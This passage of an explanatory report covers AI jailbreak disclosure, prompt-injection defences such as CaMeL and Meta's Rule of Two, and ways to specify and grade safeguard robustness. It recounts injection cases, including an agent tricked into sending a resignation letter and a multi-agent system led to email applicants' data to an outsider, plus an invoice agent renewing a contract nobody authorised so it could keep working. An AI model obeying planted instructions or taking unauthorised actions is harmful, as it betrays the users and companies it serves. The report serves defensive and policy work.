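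They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies use bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must be admitted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's grading under a rubric they can't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary programmes for reporting security flaws, though SpaceXAI gives an email address for problems with its models. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

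Researchers also take a legal risk, because looking for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and companies' promises not to pursue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Developers have reasons to avoid reports too. A written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence, and admitting to a universal jailbreak damages its reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this may explain some of the silence, though they have no direct evidence of the companies' motives.

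Some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a jailbreak published before the developer had fixed it. But Anthropic's weapons-related programme requires researchers to get permission to disclose even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. The agreements also leave unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness, so that model may stay vulnerable after the first developer fixes its own.

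Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing, and Anthropic has warned that without well-paid channels a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

Google gives a different reason for not treating jailbreaks like ordinary security flaws. It says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 repair suggests that a developer can block one reported technique within weeks, but it doesn't show how well the new classifier stops variations on that technique. Even if fixes take as long as Google says, a report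 would still let a company watch for the technique and investigate the accounts using it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading rubrics and limit how long researchers have to stay silent. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the government at the same time, and allow publication after a reasonable period for repairs. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process, but developers are free to ignore it.

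## The view that the system's powers should be limited instead

Classifiers and monitoring will sometimes miss a dangerous request. Limiting the system's powers makes those misses less harmful, because a prompt can't make a system do something it is unable to do. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty one, whatever the prompt. On this view, developers should meet the strict standard through the system's design. They should work out what attackers could do if they took over the system, and then remove the powers that would let them cause a catastrophe.

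Limiting a system's powers is easiest when the system is an agent. Many people who build or assess agents now recommend this approach, because they doubt that anyone can make a model reliably ignore planted instructions.

### Why prompt injection will probably remain

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which an attacker types database commands into a box meant for something like a name, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command, so that the database never runs the rest. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the NCSC, David C warned that language models may never get an equally complete fix. He advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls what the model reads can make it do anything its tools allow.

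OpenAI came to a similar conclusion two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns a web browser with a built-in agent. The company had trained an AI model to search for injections. One of them made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent to resist the attacks it had found, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

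OpenAI's later publications take the same view. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks of con artists, and that filters for malicious text usually miss well-developed attacks. Detecting one is like detecting a lie, often without the context needed to check it. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting the damage a manipulated agent can do, much as a shop caps the refunds its staff may give. Its guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) tells companies to assume that anything an agent reads may be hostile, and not to let it authorise a consequential action on its own.

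### Separating instructions from data

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted material, such as emails or web pages, and writes a short program that sets out every step of the task. The quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it can check a security rule, such as one against sending private data to people who aren't allowed to see it.

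Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. The program reads the calendar, has the quarantined model tidy up the text, and emails it to the boss. Someone who hides instructions in a calendar entry can't add a step, because the program was complete before either model read the calendar. CaMeL therefore provides what security engineers call control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data can't add actions to the plan. But the hidden text can still change what the email says.

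The security rules have to protect the content of the actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 trials of one category of attack succeeded against one model when the rules were off. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

CaMeL is one of several related designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

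| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make it pick the wrong action, if the injection is in the user's own request | Any request the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of those actions, such as the text of an email | The ability to change its plan after seeing the results |
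| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document | Tasks that don't divide up this way |
| Dual model | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns | The planner's view of the data |
| Code then execute | The agent writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles | Tasks that it can't program in advance |
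| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before writing the reply | Influence the step before the deletion | Details of the request that would have improved the reply |

All six patterns give up some generality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they ask which narrower agents would still be useful.

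Published estimates of how much such limits reduce a system's usefulness vary widely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across 949 attack attempts per model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

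Even without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so on this test the design prevented very few attacks on the best models and made them much less useful. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a score of zero doesn't show that a model could resist attackers who adapt. Control-flow integrity is valuable against such attackers because its protection doesn't depend on how they word an attack.

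Other tests found a larger loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67% from CaMeL's original evaluation. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL and had an interest in the result, so 30% may be too low, but the gap between 30% and 67% suggests that the loss depends heavily on the model and the set-up. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than simple filters.

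CaMeL's guarantee covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database led the system to email the applicants' details to an outsider as well. The first two agents treated the database text as data, but the third received it in a message from another agent and treated the whole message as an instruction from its user. The team fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. No attack in the tests then succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

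Agents that look at a screen and click are harder to protect, because the planner has to prepare for screens it will never see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner handled this by writing much longer programs, which averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for text-based tasks. About half of the steps were for situations that didn't arise. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. Attackers couldn't add steps, but they could still trick an agent into following the wrong branch of its plan, for example by getting it to click a disguised advertisement. Security rules help less here. A developer can write a rule about who may receive an email, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

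### Limiting permissions

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that developers can apply without redesigning the agent. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

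Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing data or communicating externally. An outsider who wants to steal a user's private emails by prompt injection needs the agent to have all three. If a task requires all three, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or some equally reliable check. The rule guards against the worst results of prompt injection, but not against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted instructions could satisfy the rule and still delete the only copy of a company's records.

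Least privilege is a long-standing security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, so an agent that summarises files has no permission to delete them. The NCSC's post recommends a simple version that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company wouldn't let a stranger use its payment system, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to use it either.

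Spending limits and rate limits cap what an agent can do with its remaining permissions. OpenAI's August guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can do before an independent person or system has to make another decision. The term is useful for applying the strict standard to agents, because if an agent's maximum completed effect falls short of a catastrophe, no prompt can cause one through that agent's actions.

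That conclusion depends on the developer having thought of every route to harm, including combinations of permissions that are safe separately. It also assumes that the limits are outside the agent's control, in software it can't break, which becomes a less safe assumption as models get better at finding software flaws. Many copies of an agent could together do what one copy can't, so some limits have to apply to all of them at once.

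The usual limit on irreversible actions is human approval. This works only if the person pays attention, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Even an attentive person may miss private data hidden in an ordinary-looking message. Tallam and Miller suggest asking less often. An agent could read unrestricted data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files based on untrusted data, and need stronger approval before sending money or email.

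### An agent that reads email and pays bills

Suppose a small company lets an agent read its inbox and pay suppliers from an account holding $200,000. If the agent reads every email and can pay anyone, a single hostile email could cost the company the whole balance.

CaMeL removes part of this risk. If the owner asks for a summary of today's email, the plan contains no payment, so no email can cause one. If she asks the agent to pay a particular invoice, the plan contains one payment, and an email can't add a second. But the agent takes the amount and the account number from the invoice, so a forged invoice could still redirect the money. The company therefore needs a rule that account numbers may come only from its supplier records.

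The owner might also tell the agent to do whatever the emails ask. The attacker's instructions would then be part of the task, so separating them from the owner's wouldn't help. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's designers exclude payments made on a document's instructions from the threats they cover.

Under Meta's rule, this agent has all three properties and can't work unsupervised. The company could let it read email only from known suppliers, but a criminal might hack a supplier's account. The company could also remove the agent's ability to pay and have it prepare payments for a person to send, which is safer but saves less time.

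Limits built into the payment system cap the possible loss. Suppose the system pays only suppliers on a list that the agent can't edit, with a maximum of $1,000 per payment and $3,000 per day, and someone checks the account every week. An attacker with complete control of the agent could then misdirect at most $21,000 before the next check, and the money would go to existing suppliers, who would probably return it. Without the daily limit, the agent could empty the account in 200 payments of $1,000.

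Larger payments would need a person's approval. Suppose, as an invented example, that the approver catches 90% of forged requests at first, but only 50% after months of approving genuine ones. If the approver judged each request independently, the chance of at least one of four forgeries getting through would rise from 34% to 94%. The company could lose that much protection even if its software stayed the same. The approver will do better if each request shows the amount, the destination account and any recent change to it, rather than just a familiar supplier's name.

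Spending limits don't prevent every kind of harm. In an example from OpenAI's August guide, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody authorised. The agent might also reveal confidential information it has read. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before a message goes out doesn't remove the agent's access to sensitive records or stop it from disclosing them some other way.

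A water company could use the same method to prevent a catastrophe. If an agent adjusts the chlorine dose, separate equipment could block any dose above a safe level. The company wouldn't need to know which prompts might lead the agent to request a dangerous dose.

### Limiting what the model knows

These designs do little to stop a user from getting dangerous advice. CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it would carry out a malicious user's plan. Meta says that its rule doesn't protect against uplift to attackers. A chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen only produces text, and the user carries out the dangerous action later, in a laboratory that the developer doesn't control.

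Just as developers can remove a system's permissions, they can build a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering greatly reduced what the models knew about these threats, with no measurable loss on unrelated subjects.

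The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this, outperforming existing safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. This resistance is especially useful for open-weight models, because users can remove their other safeguards.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool, so an attacker who already has the right documents could get help understanding them. The models are also small by frontier standards, and a much more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed from the general biology that remained. Filtering caused no measurable loss on unrelated subjects, but a vaccine researcher might still find the model much less useful.

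Filtering is even less suited to preventing cyber attacks. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, and both depend on understanding code. A developer would have trouble removing the dangerous skills without making the model worse at programming.

### Limiting who can use the model

Developers can instead keep a skill in the model and restrict who may use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers.

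Reserving a model's full powers for vetted users limits the public's power less than it seems to. Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and the public version of Astra depends on them too. A good enough jailbreak could therefore give a member of the public much of what the developer meant to withhold. The restriction is much firmer when the public has no version of the model at all, as with the Mythos model of April 2026.

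Vetted access can also fail if a criminal steals a vetted user's account or an employee misuses one. About 160 organisations had access to the April model. If each independently had a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one such loss in a year would be about 80%. OpenAI's August guide advises companies to give agents credentials that expire quickly. This would give a thief less time, but a few hours might be enough to find a critical flaw in widely used software.

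Vetting a user also doesn't ensure that what their agent reads is safe. A trustworthy security company might have its agent examine malicious code, which could contain planted instructions. The agent would be exposed to this prompt injection while running on a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Such a company needs strict limits on its agent's permissions even after passing the developer's checks.

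If a developer doesn't release a model, no outside user can jailbreak it unless someone steals it or gets into the company's systems. This is the strongest protection against malicious users, but it also denies the model to everyone else, including people who would use it to find and repair software flaws. Attackers can still reach the model through prompt injection if the developer's own agents use it to read web pages or outside code, so the developer has to limit those agents' permissions as well.

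## How the standard could be written down

Preventing any single prompt from being enough to cause a catastrophe is a goal rather than a rule. Two regulators who accept this goal could write rules such that the same model passes one regulator's and fails the other's, if they assume different attackers or define a successful attack differently.

### What a specification has to fix

A rule that testers can apply has to fix at least six things:

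- the harms it covers
- the attacker's skill, budget and access
- what counts as a successful attack
- the existing tools to compare the model with
- how probable a catastrophe may be
- how long the developer has to repair a bypass

Any one of the six terms could decide whether the following invented model passes. Amateurs attacked it for a week without success. Five specialists with ten weeks found a reusable jailbreak that got detailed answers to six of eight questions about cyber attacks, but nothing about biological weapons. Weaker models already on sale could answer the same six questions. The developer blocked the jailbreak 12 days after learning of it, and estimates that misuse of the model would cause one catastrophe in 5,000 years.

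| Term | The model passes if the rule specifies | It fails if the rule specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Biological weapons only | Cyber attacks as well |
| Attacker | An amateur with a week | Five specialists with ten weeks |
| Success | Answers to all eight questions | Answers to more than five |
| Baseline | Everything available today, including weaker models | The tools of 2023 |
| Probability | At most one catastrophe in 1,000 years | At most one in 10,000 years |
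| Repair | Within 30 days | Within a week |

Published documents already differ on several of these terms. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

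The assumed attacker can vary even within one document, so safeguards that meet one of its requirements could easily fail another. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, safeguards should stop individuals and fairly small teams from getting help with known chemical and biological weapons. For new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, the safeguards should hold against a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities.

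The choice of baseline affects how strict the rule remains over time. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks instead uses whatever tools exist at the time of the rating. A moving baseline like this measures well how much one jailbreak adds. But if every company's models become more dangerous together, each jailbreak adds little to what the others already offer, so the rule gets weaker as the total danger grows. A fixed baseline avoids this, but a model can then fail for giving help that anyone can get elsewhere.

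### Putting a number on the risk

Nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe directly, because catastrophes are too rare. One way to estimate it is to multiply the number of attempts by the chance of each step that has to go right for the attacker:

catastrophes per year = serious attempts per year × chance of a bypass × chance that the output is useful × chance of escaping detection × chance of completing the plan

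Suppose that 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt. One in 100 gets past the safeguards, half of those get something useful, a fifth of those escape detection, and one in 100 of those completes the plan. All of these figures are invented. The result is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.01,

or one catastrophe per century on average.

A limit of one in 10,000 years, the same as the US benchmark for reactor core damage, would require a risk 100 times lower. A developer that relied only on stopping bypasses would have to reduce them from one in 100 attempts to one in 10,000. An attempt here means a whole project, including every reworded prompt, so if a project involved 100 independent prompts, the chance of a bypass per prompt would have to be about one in a million. Alternatively, the developer could make bypasses ten times rarer and cut the chance of escaping detection from 20% to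 2%. Two tenfold improvements are probably easier than one hundredfold improvement, which is a reason to use defence in depth.

However, each chance in the formula must be measured on the people who got through the previous step, who aren't typical attackers. Suppose the ten people who bypass the safeguards each year are all experts. They might escape detection 80% of the time instead of 20%, and complete the plan 10% of the time instead of 1%. The risk would then be 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.4 catastrophes a year, 40 times the first estimate. A developer who measured each chance on average attackers would miss this higher risk.

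Errors in the five figures also multiply. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true risk could in the extreme case be anywhere from about two catastrophes a year to one in 24,000 years. Independent errors would partly cancel out, so the likely error would be closer to a factor of 12, which is still too large for a regulator to distinguish one catastrophe in 2,000 years from one in 10,000.

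Experience can't settle the question either, because it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one catastrophe in 10,000 years. The regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each developer or to all of them together. If five developers each just met it, the combined risk would be one catastrophe in 2,000 years.

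The formula is still worth using, because developers who apply it have to state which step they rely on and what evidence they have for that step. But a regulator who treated the final number as a measurement would be trusting it far too much.

### Banning bypasses, limiting their frequency or raising their cost

A ban on any bypass is the easiest rule to write, and one working jailbreak is enough to prove a breach. But testers can never prove compliance, and the rule would treat a bypass that gets the answer to a textbook exercise the same as one that gets instructions for making a pathogen. It would also discourage testing, because a company that found and fixed twenty jailbreaks would have a worse record than one that never looked.

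A rule could instead limit how often attacks succeed. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a measure of this kind called the Resilience Gap. Testers record how often a model responds safely to ordinary test prompts, then repeat the test with publicly known jailbreaks and subtract the second rate from the first. If a model responds safely to 99% of the ordinary prompts and 84% of the jailbreak prompts, the gap is 15 percentage points.

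This is easy to repeat and to compare between models. But a model that responds safely 70% of the time normally and 65% under attack has a gap of only 5 points, so a rule would need to set a minimum rate of safe responses under attack as well as a maximum gap. More importantly for catastrophic harm, results on public jailbreaks are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a new one invented by a specialist.

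Setting a minimum cost for breaking the safeguards deals with that person more directly. The rule might require finding a universal jailbreak to cost at least $1 million in skilled labour. Security engineers rate safes and locks in a similar way, and developers can test whether a model meets the rule by paying people to attack it.

The cost of a jailbreak is ambiguous. In about 1,700 hours of testing the production version of Anthropic's newer classifiers, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. At an assumed $200 an hour, it cost $6,000 if we count only the successful effort and $340,000 if we count everyone's. The larger figure is the better estimate for an attacker who doesn't know in advance which approach will work, though someone with the right idea would pay closer to $6,000.

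The cost also drops sharply once someone publishes the jailbreak, so a minimum cost only makes sense with a deadline for fixing it. The minimum should depend on what the attacker stands to gain. A criminal gang that expects to steal $10 million would pay $1 million for a jailbreak, whereas a lone extremist probably couldn't raise the money.

### Anthropic's severity scale

A severity scale grades each jailbreak after someone finds it, on the assumption that jailbreaks will happen. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It then published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes.

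| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single software vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
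| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is about hacking skill, not skill in using language models, which falls under ease of weaponisation. A jailbreak could therefore be very hard to use and still add a great deal to an expert hacker's capabilities. If the model produces many false leads that only an expert could sort out, the capability gain score falls because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

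The evaluator adds up the four scores to get a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, evaluators can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a fix isn't likely soon, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others, or if a single output is severe enough by itself.

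*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off the model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A harmless SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0. Finding the Log4Shell flaw before any other tool could is serious, but finding it today is CJS-0, only because the baseline has changed.

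On this scale, a jailbreak that works with a single prompt scores higher on one of four axes. A single prompt that unlocks nothing new is still rated CJS-0. Anthropic treats the number of prompts as a measure of the attacker's effort, and has in effect rejected the literal reading of "one bad prompt".

Adding the scores is reasonable if each one works like a logarithm, so that one more point means several times more danger. Risk depends on multiplying factors, and adding logarithmic scores amounts to multiplying the factors behind them. But addition can produce odd rankings. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4. An expert-level jailbreak that worked on only one vulnerability, but was public and easy to use, would score 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12. One that gave a small gain across many attacks, and was equally public and easy to use, would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. If the one vulnerability were in software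 that runs half the world's banks, the first jailbreak would be far worse. The evaluator can raise the level in such cases, but this relies on the evaluator's judgement.

The evaluator may also have an interest in the result. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass, weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did, so the capability gain would be zero and the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would probably be rated CJS-0. That may well be correct, but the scale rates only what someone has already extracted, and on 12 June the government was worried about what a variation on the bypass might extract next. A low rating in the first hours after a discovery would need a warning that testers hadn't yet tried the variations.

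### Critics and rival scales

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US government agencies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first. The federal cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach, and now also considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. The author expects jailbreak scores to need the same correction. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers, but the CJS axes don't distinguish between them.

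This criticism is fair, and it matters for the strict standard because the agent's permissions may determine whether one prompt can cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't know how every customer uses its model. A developer might therefore rate the jailbreak and leave each customer to adjust the rating for its own systems. Based on experience with CVSS, Resilient Cyber predicts that most organisations won't make those adjustments.

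The author also objects that companies shouldn't own a scale that grades their own products. He would prefer to merge it with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System of OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. He is a founding member of that project, so he has an interest too, though its founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but want versions for other catastrophic risks, particularly biology. If developers keep grading jailbreaks themselves, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to publish how often it did so. That would make it harder for companies to grade jailbreaks too leniently without anyone noticing.

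*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes four axes for the US government to use in assessing jailbreaks. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak unlocks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain it. The fourth, which Anthropic's draft lacks, is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or a long task that an agent carries out on its own. Depth matters because a jailbreak that lasts through a day of an agent's work could give the attacker a finished cyber attack instead of a single answer.

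CNAS also wants officials to test each reported jailbreak and its variants on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. The response could range from a simple repair to identity checks or a shutdown. This process might have resolved the argument over Fable 5 much sooner.

An older scale shows how much the choice of axes matters. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. How many developers and models the jailbreak affects counts for 40% of the score, how well it adapts to other subjects for 30%, and how dangerous the outputs are for 30%. A jailbreak that gets full marks for adaptability and danger but affects only one developer in five and one model in ten scores 6.65. One that works on every model and subject but gets only half marks for danger scores 8.5. That ranking makes sense for a bounty programme looking for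 widespread weaknesses, but it could be backwards for preventing catastrophes, since the one vulnerable model might be the only one capable of serious harm.

To turn any of these scales into a standard, a regulator would still have to say what each level requires, such as a repair within two days for CJS-4 and within a month for CJS-2. In its announcements, Anthropic promises immediate action only for the most severe class and names no level at which a developer should withdraw a model.

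### What companies promise

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes what the leading developers' safety policies have in common. Each company identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. The policies are much vaguer about how well the safeguards must work than about which capabilities require them.

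For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says a developer should make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". This standard is a matter of degree. "Difficult" refers to how much effort a bypass takes, "reliably" to how often it works, and "sustainably" to how long it works before the developer fixes it. A jailbreak that worked once in fifty tries, or that Anthropic blocked within a day, would arguably be acceptable. But the policy doesn't set a threshold for any of the three.

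The sentence is also a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it unconditionally. The company itself plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. That can be tested, but the benchmark isn't very high, since four people got past that generation in the public test of February 2025. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation continuously but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

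The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Yet the table of thresholds in the July version of Anthropic's main safety policy has no row for cyber attacks, the subject of the Fable 5 dispute, so the severity scale has no corresponding threshold there.

OpenAI says safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what this means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the new version, argues that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, so the document is not much of a commitment. The criticism seems right about robustness, because without a stated level a company can always argue that the remaining risk is small enough.

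According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It is the company's first model to reach the framework's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", which requires stronger safeguards. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. By November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that it judges at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

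Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has called for a safety case since February 2025. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company makes it generally available only after an internal governance body judges the case adequate. This framework, too, relies on the company's judgement instead of a number.

Anthropic's policy once listed specific controls for each level of capability, but the company found such lists too rigid for future models. It now prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. Anthropic admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, so it wants outside bodies, and eventually regulators, to decide which arguments are good enough.

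### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Companies can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code calls for safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example. It also calls for companies to define measurable risk tiers in advance and explain which they will accept. A company could use these tiers to set itself a numerical limit on bypasses, but the Code doesn't supply one.

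California's act relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The act sets a numerical threshold for harm, at 50 deaths or injuries, but not for how robust the safeguards must be. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

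Requiring a company to follow its own framework can turn a voluntary promise into a legal obligation, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. If a developer published a limit of one universal jailbreak a year and testers found two, the state could take it to court, but if it had promised "appropriate" safeguards, the state would have to argue over what the word means. Companies have separated their legal documents from their broader policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU, and Anthropic says it handles statutory definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents.

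None of these policies or laws specifies how often attackers may get past a safeguard, or how much time, money or effort that must take. This is understandable, since nobody can yet measure either well enough to enforce a limit, and a number fixed in 2025 might have been obsolete a year later. But it means a company can declare its safeguards sufficient without saying what result would have shown they weren't.

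### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out five steps for assembling the evidence. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why all of this is enough. The first step covers much of what a specification must define. Writing these requirements down before testing makes it harder for a developer to redefine success after seeing the results.

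*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could turn such evidence into an estimate of risk. A red team attacks the safeguards, and the developer records how much effort each successful attack takes. The developer then uses these records in a mathematical model to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up when misuse takes that much effort, and how much harm the rest would do. It keeps updating the estimate after release so it can respond when a new jailbreak makes misuse easier.

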